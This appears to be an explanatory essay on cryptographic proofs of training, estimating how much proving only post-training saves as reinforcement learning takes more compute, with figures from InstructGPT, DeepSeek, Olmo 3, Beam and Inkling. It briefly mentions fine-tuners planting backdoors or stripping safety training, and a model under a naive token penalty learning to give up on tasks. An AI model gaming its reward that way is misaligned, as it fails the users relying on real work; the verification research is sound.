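# How much is saved by proving only the post-training of an AI model, now that reinforcement learning takes more of the compute

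## What a proof of training is, and why proving only the last stage looked cheap

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a particular training procedure produced a particular AI model. An outsider can check the proof without repeating the training or seeing the training data or the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). A regulator could use it to check that a developer trained a model as declared, and a rightsholder could use it to check that the training data contained none of its works. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving the full training process "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale" (the transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models). A common proposal is therefore to prove only the last stage of training, on the assumption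 that it is a tiny part of the whole.

### How a language model is made

A large language model starts with random weights. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of data. The resulting base model continues texts fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Developers work on this in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Older papers often call all of post-training fine-tuning.

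OpenAI followed the classic order of post-training when it built InstructGPT, a family of models, from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, hired labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labelers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning (RL) came last. The model answered prompts, the reward model scored each complete answer, called a rollout, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

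When a task has a checkable answer, a program can replace the reward model. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives the usual objective. A rollout receives a reward of 1 if its mathematical answer matches the known one or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. The objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model whose post-training ends with an RL stage like this. Its developers trained no reward model because every prompt in their RL data had an unambiguous automatic check.

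All these stages consist of update steps. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error of the output. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error. The optimizer update then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest form,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

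where $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the gradient that the backward pass yields, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. RL adds work between the updates, because its training data do not exist beforehand: the model has to generate the rollouts, token by token.

### What the proof certifies

The first part of a proof of training is a commitment, a short fingerprint of data such as a dataset or a set of weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes commitments as hiding, meaning the fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning whoever published it cannot later pass off other data as the original. A developer that publishes a commitment to its weights on release day cannot swap the model afterwards and still prove things about the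 new one under the old fingerprint.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking such a proof typically takes much less work than redoing the computation. It also warns that people in blockchain often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean only that a proof is short.

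*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a party correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, and reveals nothing more about the model or the data. The training procedure is public, because the verifier has to know what the prover claims to have run.

For a concrete protocol, take ZkAudit, the system that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built for small image classifiers and recommender systems. The developer commits to each example in the dataset and publishes the commitments. It draws the order of the examples from a public source of randomness, so that it cannot pick an order that suits it. Then it proves the training one batch at a time, and at the end it publishes these proofs together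 with a commitment to the finished weights. Written out, the developer proves that it knows data $D$ and weights $w_0, \dots, w_T$ such that $D$, $w_0$ and $w_T$ match the published commitments and

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, D_t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T-1,$$

where $U$ is the declared update step, $D_t$ the batch used in step $t$, and $T$ the number of steps.

The work of proving comes from those $T$ equations, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in each one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists among these values the outputs of every layer, the table lookups that stand in for non-linear functions, and all the gradients. Proving twice as many steps of the same size therefore takes about twice as much work.

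Kaizen, the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, combines the proofs of all training steps so far into a single proof, whose size and checking time don't grow with the length of training. But the prover still needs 22 minutes for each step, even for an image network with only 10 million parameters. A thousand steps would take 15 days, and ten thousand would take five months.

A developer can shorten the chain by starting it later. Suppose pretraining ends after step $K$. The developer commits to $w_K$, the base model, and proves only the equations from $t = K$ onward. This is a stage-wise proof, which covers one stage and takes the base model as given. ZkAudit already allowed for this, since its chain may begin at random weights or at a public pretrained model, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran their end-to-end image tests on fine-tuning. Steps differ in size between stages, so the saving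 depends more on the amount of computation in the skipped steps than on their number.

### The evidence for a cheap last stage

OpenAI published that amount for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues count in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second for a whole day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Their figures for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, are these (the percentages follow by division):

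| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RL | 60 | 1.6% |

Together the two later stages come to 1.8 percent of pretraining compute, so a proof of only InstructGPT's post-training would have left out 98 percent of the computation. Ouyang and colleagues called the compute for these stages "modest relative to pretraining" to argue that making existing models follow instructions was more worthwhile than training larger ones. The same figures also support proving only post-training. RL took twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, so even in 2022 it made up almost all of the post-training compute.

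*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) generalized this finding by surveying techniques for improving a model after pretraining. It estimated that the one-time training for a technique typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Most of the estimates are arithmetic on published details. For Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that learned to use tools such as a calculator, the paper multiplied 2,000 steps by 128 sequences per step, 1,024 tokens per sequence, 6 billion parameters and 6 operations per parameter and token. That gives roughly $10^{19}$ FLOP, compared with $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ for pretraining.

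Ten of the techniques in their summary table come with an estimate of a training cost, and seven of these fall below 1 percent. The exceptions are worth a look:

- Adding a text-retrieval mechanism to a finished model cost at most 3.3 percent.
- Orca, a small model that learned from the detailed explanations of larger ones, needed about 2.5 percent.
- Minerva, which Google made by training its PaLM model further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, needed about 10 percent. (This estimate compares hours of processor time, where most of the others compare FLOP or tokens.)

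Proving the last stage took little compute only when the developer trained on little data in that stage, which was not the case for Minerva.

The survey also supports a general rule less strongly than its headline suggests. Its entries are mostly single techniques, but a developer may apply several to the same base model before release, and the compute they use adds up. InstructGPT is the only entry for which Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute used by an RL stage. They put all of InstructGPT's post-training at about 0.31 percent, whereas OpenAI's own figures give 1.8 percent, nearly six times as much.

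The two sources give nearly the same figure for supervised fine-tuning (0.14 and 0.13 percent), but for RL the survey gives 0.17 percent and OpenAI's figures give 1.6 percent. Davidson and colleagues multiplied 256,000 rollouts by 2,048 tokens each and divided by the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's pretraining, which assumes that a token takes the same compute in RL as in pretraining. It takes more in RL, because the model has to generate the token before learning from it and the reward model has to process it too. OpenAI also mixed extra updates on pretraining data into this stage. This additional compute probably accounts for most of the difference, though the published totals are not enough to confirm it. Counting tokens can understate the compute of an RL stage by close to a factor of ten.

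Even with the higher figure, post-training's share stayed below 2 percent, so in 2023 it was reasonable to treat post-training as a negligible part of the cost of a large model.

### Why work on proofs began with fine-tuning

Papers that build proofs of fine-tuning mostly argue in their introductions from problems of trust between companies, not from these numbers. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) even calls fine-tuning "computationally demanding". It considers a customer who hands the job to an outside platform and cannot tell whether the platform did it correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) starts from doubts about which data went into a model, and its proof runs from a public set of starting weights to the released model.

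Balan and colleagues mention that fine-tuning spares a company from retraining a model from scratch, but they argue for proving it on legal grounds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that substantially fine-tunes somebody else's model may count as its provider, and auditors will then want evidence of what it did. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) addresses the danger that a fine-tuner plants a backdoor or strips out safety training, and notes only in passing that fine-tuning "reduces training cost". Its protocol proves that the released model differs from a trusted base model only in a permitted way, for instance in a limited number of weights, and does not prove the training steps.

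In most of these settings, the party that fine-tunes the model never ran the pretraining, so the question of proving it does not come up. But a developer that trains its own model from start to finish would leave pretraining out of the proof because of the expense.

One technical argument in this literature does concern how much computation a proof takes. Xia and colleagues call parameter-efficient fine-tuning "the natural starting point" for proofs of training, because it changes only a small adapter and leaves the large base model fixed. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, the adapter is a small set of extra weights. The prover can commit to the base model once, reuse that commitment, and prove weight updates only for the adapter, although the data still pass through the whole network. Each training step therefore takes less computation to prove, but the number of steps is unaffected.

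A developer that updates all the weights in post-training gets no such saving. Balan and colleagues expect existing proofs of training to work for full fine-tuning with minor adjustments for the new data and starting weights. This suggests that proving a fine-tuning step takes about as much computation as proving a pretraining step of the same size. For that developer, proving only the last stage saves computation only if that stage is short.

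The evidence that the last stage is short comes from GPT-3 and its contemporaries. OpenAI trained the reward model for its RL stage on rankings by about 40 contractors. An automatic checker can score as many rollouts as a developer will pay to generate, without contractors, and developers have since put far more compute into RL. The last stage may no longer be so small a part of training that proving it alone saves nearly the whole cost of proving all of it.

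## How the saving depends on the last stage's share of compute

How much a developer saves by proving only post-training depends on how much compute post-training takes relative to pretraining, and on whether a unit of compute is harder to prove in one stage than in the other.

### The saving factor

$C_{\text{pre}}$ and $C_{\text{post}}$ are the FLOP of pretraining and post-training. They include only the final run, since a proof of the released weights does not have to cover a developer's experiments and failed runs. The prover overhead is the compute used to produce a proof divided by the compute used in the computation it covers. It may differ between the stages, so it is $k_{\text{pre}}$ for pretraining and $k_{\text{post}}$ for post-training.

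In systems like ZkAudit and Kaizen, the prover works through the training step by step, so the cost of a proof grows in proportion to the computation. A proof of the whole run costs

$$k_{\text{pre}}\,C_{\text{pre}} + k_{\text{post}}\,C_{\text{post}},$$

and a proof of post-training alone costs only the second term. The saving factor $S$ is the first cost divided by the second:

$$S = \frac{k_{\text{pre}}\,C_{\text{pre}} + k_{\text{post}}\,C_{\text{post}}}{k_{\text{post}}\,C_{\text{post}}} = 1 + \frac{k_{\text{pre}}}{k_{\text{post}}}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{pre}}}{C_{\text{post}}}.$$

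Now let $r = C_{\text{post}}/C_{\text{pre}}$ be the compute ratio and $\rho = k_{\text{post}}/k_{\text{pre}}$ the ratio of the two overheads. Then

$$S = 1 + \frac{1}{\rho r}.$$

If a FLOP costs the same to prove in both stages, $\rho$ is 1 and the saving depends on $r$ alone:

| Compute ratio $r$ (FLOP) | Saving factor $S$ | Share of the proving cost avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0165 | 62 | 98% |
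| 0.05 | 21 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 91% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.7 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 20% |

The first row is InstructGPT's RL stage. Adding its supervised fine-tuning raises $r$ to 0.018 and lowers $S$ to 57. While $r$ is this small, $S$ is close to $1/r$, so doubling post-training compute roughly halves the saving. Most of the saving is gone before $r$ reaches 1. Raising $r$ from 1 to 4 only lowers $S$ from 2 to 1.25. $S$ never falls below 1, because a proof of the whole run always includes everything in the proof of its last stage.

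The last column falls much more slowly at first, which can obscure how much the remaining cost grows. At $r = 0.1$ a developer still avoids 91 percent of the proving cost, compared with 98 percent for InstructGPT, but the share the developer has to pay has risen from 1.6 percent to 9 percent.

Solving the formula for $r$ gives the largest value that still allows a given saving. A tenfold saving requires $\rho r$ to be at most 1/9, or about 11 percent, and a hundredfold saving requires it to be at most about 1 percent.

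Errors in the estimate of $r$ also matter more when $r$ is small. If an estimate of 0.05 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the saving factor could be anywhere from 11 to 41. With the same uncertainty around an estimate of 2, the range is only 1.25 to 2. A rough estimate is therefore good enough once post-training takes about as much compute as pretraining.

### When a FLOP costs more to prove in one stage

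Setting $\rho$ to 1 is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning that updates all the weights, since its steps use the same operations as pretraining steps. It is less certain for RL, because some operations take more work to prove than others.

The proof system of Liao and colleagues, which covers LoRA fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters, shows where a difference could come from. It proves matrix products with the sumcheck protocol. The prover states the product as a claim about one very large sum, and the verifier's random challenges reduce this claim, round by round, to a check at a single random point. Sumcheck cannot handle non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. These need lookup arguments, in which the prover shows that each value appears in a public table of permitted values.

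A large matrix product takes thousands of FLOP for each entry of its result. A non-linear function takes only a few, but every entry needs its own lookup, so each FLOP probably takes more work to prove. Non-linear functions make up a larger share of the computation on long texts, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length, while most of the matrix arithmetic grows only in proportion to it. RL on very long rollouts could therefore push $\rho$ above 1.

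Since $\rho$ and $r$ enter the formula only as a product, doubling $\rho$ has the same effect on $S$ as doubling the post-training compute. At $r = 0.1$, $S$ is 11 when $\rho$ is 1, but it falls to 6 when $\rho$ is 2 and rises to 21 when $\rho$ is one half. At $r = 1.7$, $S$ is only 1.3 when $\rho$ is 2 and 2.2 when $\rho$ is one half. Determining $\rho$ requires measured proving costs, and until those are available, 1 is the neutral choice.

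### Counting FLOP from tokens

The most direct way to obtain $r$ is to count tokens. By the usual approximation, a forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter and token and a backward pass takes 4. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes $6ND$ FLOP, in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning alike. (If the model activates only part of its network for each token, $N$ counts the active parameters.)

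RL takes more per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds 2 FLOP per parameter for generating the token in the first place, which makes $8ND$. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2 if a reference model also has to process the rollouts. The number of parameters cancels, and for RL without a reference model

$$r = \frac{8\,D_{\text{RL}}}{6\,D_{\text{pre}}}.$$

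This count tends to be low because it omits the attention arithmetic that builds up over long texts and any rollouts that the developer generates and then discards. Which parts of RL a proof has to cover depends on the training recipe.

Token counts show at once that the old assumption still holds for some users of proofs. Take a company that trains a low-rank adapter on 10 million tokens, on top of a model that somebody else pretrained on 2 trillion. At $6ND$ for both,

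$$r = \frac{10^7}{2 \times 10^{12}} = 5 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad S \approx 200{,}000.$$

The true value of $S$ is probably somewhat higher, because the original weights stay fixed and the computer can skip their gradients, which make up about half of the backward pass. Skipping them reduces the adapter's compute to roughly $4ND$ and raises $S$ to about 300,000. The conclusion is the same for any plausible value of $\rho$.

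The growth of RL does not reduce this company's saving either. If the model's developer ran a long RL stage before releasing the model, the company leaves that stage out of its proof too. If the developer had spent as much compute on RL as on pretraining, $S$ would double. More RL reduces the saving only for a party that has to prove the RL itself, in practice the model's developer.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

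Developers often publish the number of processors and the duration of a run, which together give GPU-hours. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, uses this unit to compare RL with pretraining. The ratio of RL to pretraining GPU-hours is about 0.05 for DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), more than 1.7 for Reflection's Beam (October 2026), and about 4, partly by estimate, for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small (November 2026). If the ratios in FLOP were the same, $S$ would be 1.6 for Beam and 1.25 for Inkling 2 Small.

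Lambert warns against reading them that way, because GPU-hours ignore utilization. A GPU that waits for data adds to the GPU-hours, but it does no arithmetic that anyone would have to prove. If $H$ is the number of GPU-hours, $P$ the peak rate of the GPU in FLOP per second and $u$ the utilization, a stage performs

$$C = 3600 \, H \, P \, u$$

FLOP. When both stages run on the same type of GPU at the same numerical precision, $P$ cancels and

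$$r = \frac{H_{\text{post}}}{H_{\text{pre}}} \cdot \frac{u_{\text{post}}}{u_{\text{pre}}}.$$

Utilization is lower in RL mainly because of the rollouts. In pretraining, a GPU processes thousands of tokens at once and uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. In generation, each rollout needs a separate forward pass for every new token, so memory speed limits the process and much of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that rollouts took 84 percent of RL time for a code model and 91 percent for a math model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 percent at 32,000 tokens or more.

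Waiting lowers utilization further, because some rollouts take far longer than others and a simple RL system cannot start the weight update until the last one finishes. In one step that *History Rhymes* monitored, the GPU that finished first was idle for about 76 percent of the rollout phase. *TIDE* (2026) found that idle and inefficient GPU time wasted 17 to 40 percent of the GPU-hours in each step. It measured this loss against the fastest generation possible on the same hardware, which is still well below the peak arithmetic rate. Eliminating all of this waste would raise utilization by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 but would not remove the memory limit.

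In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilization $u$ of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. They used these values to convert FLOP estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into dollars. At the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.125, a GPU performs half as much arithmetic in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining. An RL-to-pretraining ratio of 1.7 in GPU-hours then becomes 0.85 in FLOP, and $S$ is about 2.2 instead of 1.6.

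The result moves a good deal within these ranges. Denain and Wu also give a second range for RL in their appendix, where the simulation behind their estimates places the 10th and 90th percentiles at 0.01 and 0.10. The table applies both to a GPU-hour ratio of 1.7:

| Range for RL | RL utilization | Pretraining utilization | $r$ (FLOP) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
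| Main text, midpoints | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| Main text | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 5.1 |
| Appendix | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Appendix, midpoints | 0.055 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Appendix | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 22 |

The extreme rows combine the best case for one stage with the worst case for the other, which is unlikely within one company because slow connections between GPUs or inexperienced engineers would lower utilization in both stages. The utilizations affect $S$ only through their ratio. If both are at the low end of the main text's ranges, $S$ is 2.8, and if both are at the high end, it is 2.0. With the appendix's range for RL, $S$ is 9.8 and 3.1 respectively.

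### Checking the conversion against real runs

The assumed range for pretraining fits published figures fairly well. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, somewhat above the range. Denain and Wu chose a lower range because the H800 chips in their calculation have the same peak rate as the H100 but slower memory and connections. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for pretraining in steady operation and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts.

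Utilization in RL is harder to find, and some published figures cover only part of the system. *ThunderSync* (2026), for instance, reports utilization only for the GPUs that update the weights, excluding both the arithmetic of generation and the GPUs that perform it. The equation above needs an average over every GPU in the GPU-hour count, so it cannot use such a figure.

The Allen Institute for AI has published enough about Olmo 3, its family of open models, to calculate that average. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists GPU-hours and token counts for each training stage. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens took 1,050,287 GPU-hours on H100s. RL for its reasoning version took 95,900, of which 68,500 went to generating rollouts and 27,400 to learning from them. The ratio of RL to pretraining is 0.09 in GPU-hours, which would make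 $S$ about 12.

The tokens tell a different story. The RL stage trained on about 18.7 billion of them, so

$$r = \frac{8 \times 18.7 \times 10^{9}}{6 \times 6 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.004, \qquad S \approx 240.$$

The two answers differ by a factor of 20. Dividing these FLOP counts by the GPUs' peak capacity gives an implied utilization of about 31 percent in pretraining, well within the assumed range, and about 1.4 percent in RL. The RL figure is far below the main text's range and near the bottom of the appendix's.

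Discarded rollouts cannot explain much of the gap, because the model would have had to generate about eleven tokens for every one it trained on to bring utilization up to 5 percent. Attention over long rollouts accounts for some of the gap. But the GPUs that updated the weights also spent 75 percent of their time waiting for data, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model family's technical report.

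Reflection built a more efficient system for Beam, in which generation and weight updates run side by side and no batch waits for its slowest rollout. Olmo 3's 1.4 percent is therefore probably too low for Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists no utilization for RL, but its other figures allow a rough check. They first of all raise the GPU-hour ratio. Lambert assumed just under four weeks of pretraining, and Reflection gives 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. With about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of RL, the ratio is nearer 2.2 than 1.7. (It may be a little lower, since 10,500 was the peak number.)

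At Epoch's midpoints, a ratio of 2.2 becomes 1.1 in FLOP, and $S$ is 1.9. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so by the $8ND$ rule, an $r$ of 1.1 would require almost 20 trillion tokens of RL, or nearly 200,000 for each of the roughly 100 million rollouts. That looks like too many. The median rollout finished in about 12 minutes, and when Reflection later served the finished model at full precision to simulated coding agents, each user received 36 to 135 tokens per second, depending on load. At 100 tokens per second, a 12-minute rollout would produce 72,000 tokens. If rollouts averaged that many tokens, $r$ would be about 0.4, $S$ about 3.5, and utilization in RL between 2 and 3 percent.

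This estimate could be off by a factor of two or more. The average rollout is longer than the median one, and the model also had to read the output of its tools and reread long contexts after weight updates. Time spent waiting for tools has the opposite effect. Still, Olmo 3 and Beam both support the appendix's lower range for RL. A developer whose RL takes twice as many GPU-hours as its pretraining may therefore still save a factor of three or four by proving only post-training, compared with the 1.5 suggested by GPU-hours alone.

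### A large saving can still leave an unaffordable proof

$S$ compares two costs and is silent about the size of either. To see the difference, suppose that proving a computation costs 1,000 times as much as running it. (This is a round number for illustration, not a measurement.) With $\rho = 1$, the proof of post-training then costs $1{,}000\,r$ times as much as pretraining did:

| Case | $r$ | $S$ | Proof of post-training, in pretraining runs | Proof of the whole run, in pretraining runs |
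|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on 10 million tokens | 0.000005 | 200,000 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| InstructGPT's RL stage | 0.0165 | 62 | 16 | 1,016 |
| GPU-hour ratio of 1.7, at Epoch's midpoints | 0.85 | 2.2 | 850 | 1,850 |

In the last case, the developer would save the equivalent of 1,000 pretraining runs but still have to pay for 850. If the full proof is unaffordable, one that costs about half as much usually is too. The middle row is no better in practice, because even after a 62-fold saving, the remaining proof would cost as much as pretraining the model 16 times. So even in 2022, a small last stage was expensive to prove.

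Only the adapter's training is small enough to prove in practice. For a model with 13 billion parameters, training the adapter on 10 million tokens takes about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, or just under an hour on a single H800 at 25 percent utilization. A proof that took 1,000 times as much compute would need roughly 880 GPU-hours, which a small company could rent. Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 175,000 GPU-hours, and proving it at the same ratio would take 175 million.

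The saving $S$ and the compute needed to prove post-training can also change independently. If a developer halves pretraining compute and leaves RL as it was, $r$ doubles and $S$ falls, but proving post-training takes as much compute as before. If prover overhead falls tenfold, both proofs take a tenth of the compute and $S$ stays the same.

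## What developers have disclosed about their own training runs

Few developers publish compute figures for both pretraining and post-training, and those figures are mostly in GPU-hours. Each ratio below therefore appears first as published, then corrected for RL's lower GPU utilization. The correction uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's two sets of assumptions, which put the arithmetic in a GPU-hour of RL at 0.5 or 0.22 times that in a GPU-hour of pretraining.

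### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with an unusually complete account of its training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training thus took 0.19 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and $S$ is about 530. Pretraining lasted nearly eight weeks on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs, and post-training would have taken about two and a half hours if it had used the whole cluster.

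The utilization correction raises $S$ to between 1,100 and 2,400. This correction is probably too large, because some of those hours went to supervised fine-tuning, which keeps GPUs about as busy as pretraining does.

The figure is this low partly because DeepSeek trained V3 on reasoning taken from its R1 series of models. V3 thus gained some of the results of RL done on other models, which the 5,000 GPU-hours cannot include. DeepSeek also counts the long-text stage separately. If a developer committed to its weights before that stage, it would have to prove 124,000 GPU-hours, and $S$ would be 22 instead of 530 for the same training run.

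R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, followed in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two training runs on 512 H800 GPUs. The first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with RL alone and took about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The second trained R1 and took about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours. Preparing the data for R1's supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

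R1 starts from V3's base model, so the pretraining figure has to come from the V3 report. Lambert adds the two runs to get 0.14 million GPU-hours, then divides by the 2.66 million for V3's pretraining to get 5.3 percent. That makes $S$ about 20, or 38 to 86 after the correction.

That sum is too high for a proof of R1's weights. R1-Zero seeded reasoning behavior in the full run through training data, and R1's weights do not descend from R1-Zero's. A proof from the base model to R1 therefore has to cover only R1's own 41,000 GPU-hours, so $r$ is 1.5 percent and $S$ is 66, or 130 to 300 after the correction. (DeepSeek gives the duration as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days are 96 hours, which would make $S$ 55 before the correction.) A verifier who also wanted proof of where the seed data came from would need the proof to cover R1-Zero's run as well.

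Lambert dates "the RL era" from R1, but R1's own training still used little compute relative to pretraining. Proving only that training would have saved more than proving only InstructGPT's post-training, for which $S$ was 57 in FLOP.

### Statements without figures, July 2025 to early 2026

When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. But it gave no amount for either stage and did not state the unit. If the claim is accurate and the comparison is in FLOP, $r$ is about 1 and $S$ is about 2, compared with 66 for R1. If the comparison is in GPU-hours, $S$ is between 3 and 5.5.

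The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with much smaller ratios of RL to pretraining. RL for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 0.09 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and the token counts imply a ratio of only 0.004 in FLOP. *Olmo 3* also describes the work around the final run, which most developers leave out. Post-training took about nine days, during which the team ran each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings. Testing intermediate versions of the model also took a larger share of the compute than it had in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

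The team puts the cost of the whole effort at 2.75 million dollars, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours at 2 dollars each. Pretraining took roughly three quarters of those hours and the final RL run took 7 percent. The rest went to other training stages, repeated attempts and testing. Counting everything outside pretraining as post-training, including the attempts and tests that a proof can leave out, would raise $r$ from 0.09 to 0.31 and lower $S$ from 12 to 4.

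In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. This sets a lower limit on $r$, so $S$ must be below 11 as published and below 21 or 46 after the correction. "Cost" suggests dollars or GPU-hours, which are proportional if both stages use the same chips. It is unclear from the statement which pretraining DeepSeek meant, since V3.2 was built on earlier V3 models. If it meant the original 2.66 million GPU-hours, post-training took more than 266,000, over fifty times what DeepSeek had used to post-train V3 a year earlier.

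In early 2026, Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, stated that post-training its coding model Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pretraining the base model. $S$ would then be below 2, or below a limit somewhere from 3 to 5.5 if Cursor was comparing GPU-hours. Cursor published neither amount. If another company pretrained the base model, Cursor has no pretraining to leave out of its proof, and a high $r$ means only that proving its post-training would take more compute than proving the base model's pretraining.

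### Open models in the second half of 2026

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, published more detail in 2026, but rarely all the numbers needed to calculate a ratio. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, and the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on data from other open models. This took a small fraction of the post-training compute, and most of the rest went to RL, with more than 30 million rollouts. The company did not report GPU-hours.

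The missing quantity is the average length of a rollout. With $L$ tokens per rollout and the $8ND$ rule for RL,

$$r = \frac{8 \times 30 \times 10^{6} \times L}{6 \times 45 \times 10^{12}} \approx \frac{L}{1{,}125{,}000}.$$

Inkling's RL would have used as much compute as its pretraining only if the average rollout ran to more than 1.1 million tokens. That is very unlikely, because Inkling's context holds at most 1 million. If rollouts averaged 72,000 tokens, the rough figure for Reflection's Beam, $r$ would be about 0.06 and $S$ about 17. Thinking Machines capped rollouts at 256,000 tokens when it tested Inkling on coding tasks. If every training rollout had been that long, $r$ would be 0.23 and $S$ about 5. So even when a developer truthfully reports that RL took most of its post-training compute and involved tens of millions of rollouts, proving only post-training can still save a factor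 of five or more.

Beam, which the American company Reflection announced in October, is the best-documented case on the other side. Reflection had reason to run a lot of RL because it penalized Beam for every unnecessary token, to make the finished model cheap to use. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model under a naive penalty learns not to solve the task, because giving up takes the fewest tokens. With enough RL, he said, it learns to be brief and correct.

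Reflection reports that Beam's RL took about 7.1 million GPU-hours and its pretraining 3.2 million, a ratio of about 2.2. This gives an $S$ of 1.5, or 1.9 to 3.1 after the correction. The rough token count gave a slightly higher value, 3.5.

By the $6ND$ rule, DeepSeek-V3 and Beam each took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to pretrain. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while Beam has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. But Reflection used about fifty times as many GPU-hours for RL as DeepSeek had used for R1 and R1-Zero together, so practically the whole rise in $r$ from DeepSeek to Reflection comes from additional RL.

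Some post-training is still light, however. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper from the same month as Beam, describes turning Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into an agent that researches questions by searching. Supervised fine-tuning took about 240 GPU-hours and RL about 1,536. The RL stage had 100 steps, each with 16 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, or 12,800 rollouts, compared with Beam's 100 million.

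The paper has no figure for Alibaba's pretraining. Pretraining a 9-billion-parameter model on an assumed 10 trillion tokens would take about 600,000 GPU-hours on H800s at 25 percent utilization. On comparable GPUs, $r$ would be 0.3 percent and $S$ about 340, even before the correction.

### The ratio for Inkling 2 Small

The highest published ratio is for a model that Thinking Machines Lab announced in November 2026. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the model's improvement to changes at every step of training, including "more efficient pre-training and a large, unified RL run". The RL covered hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks.

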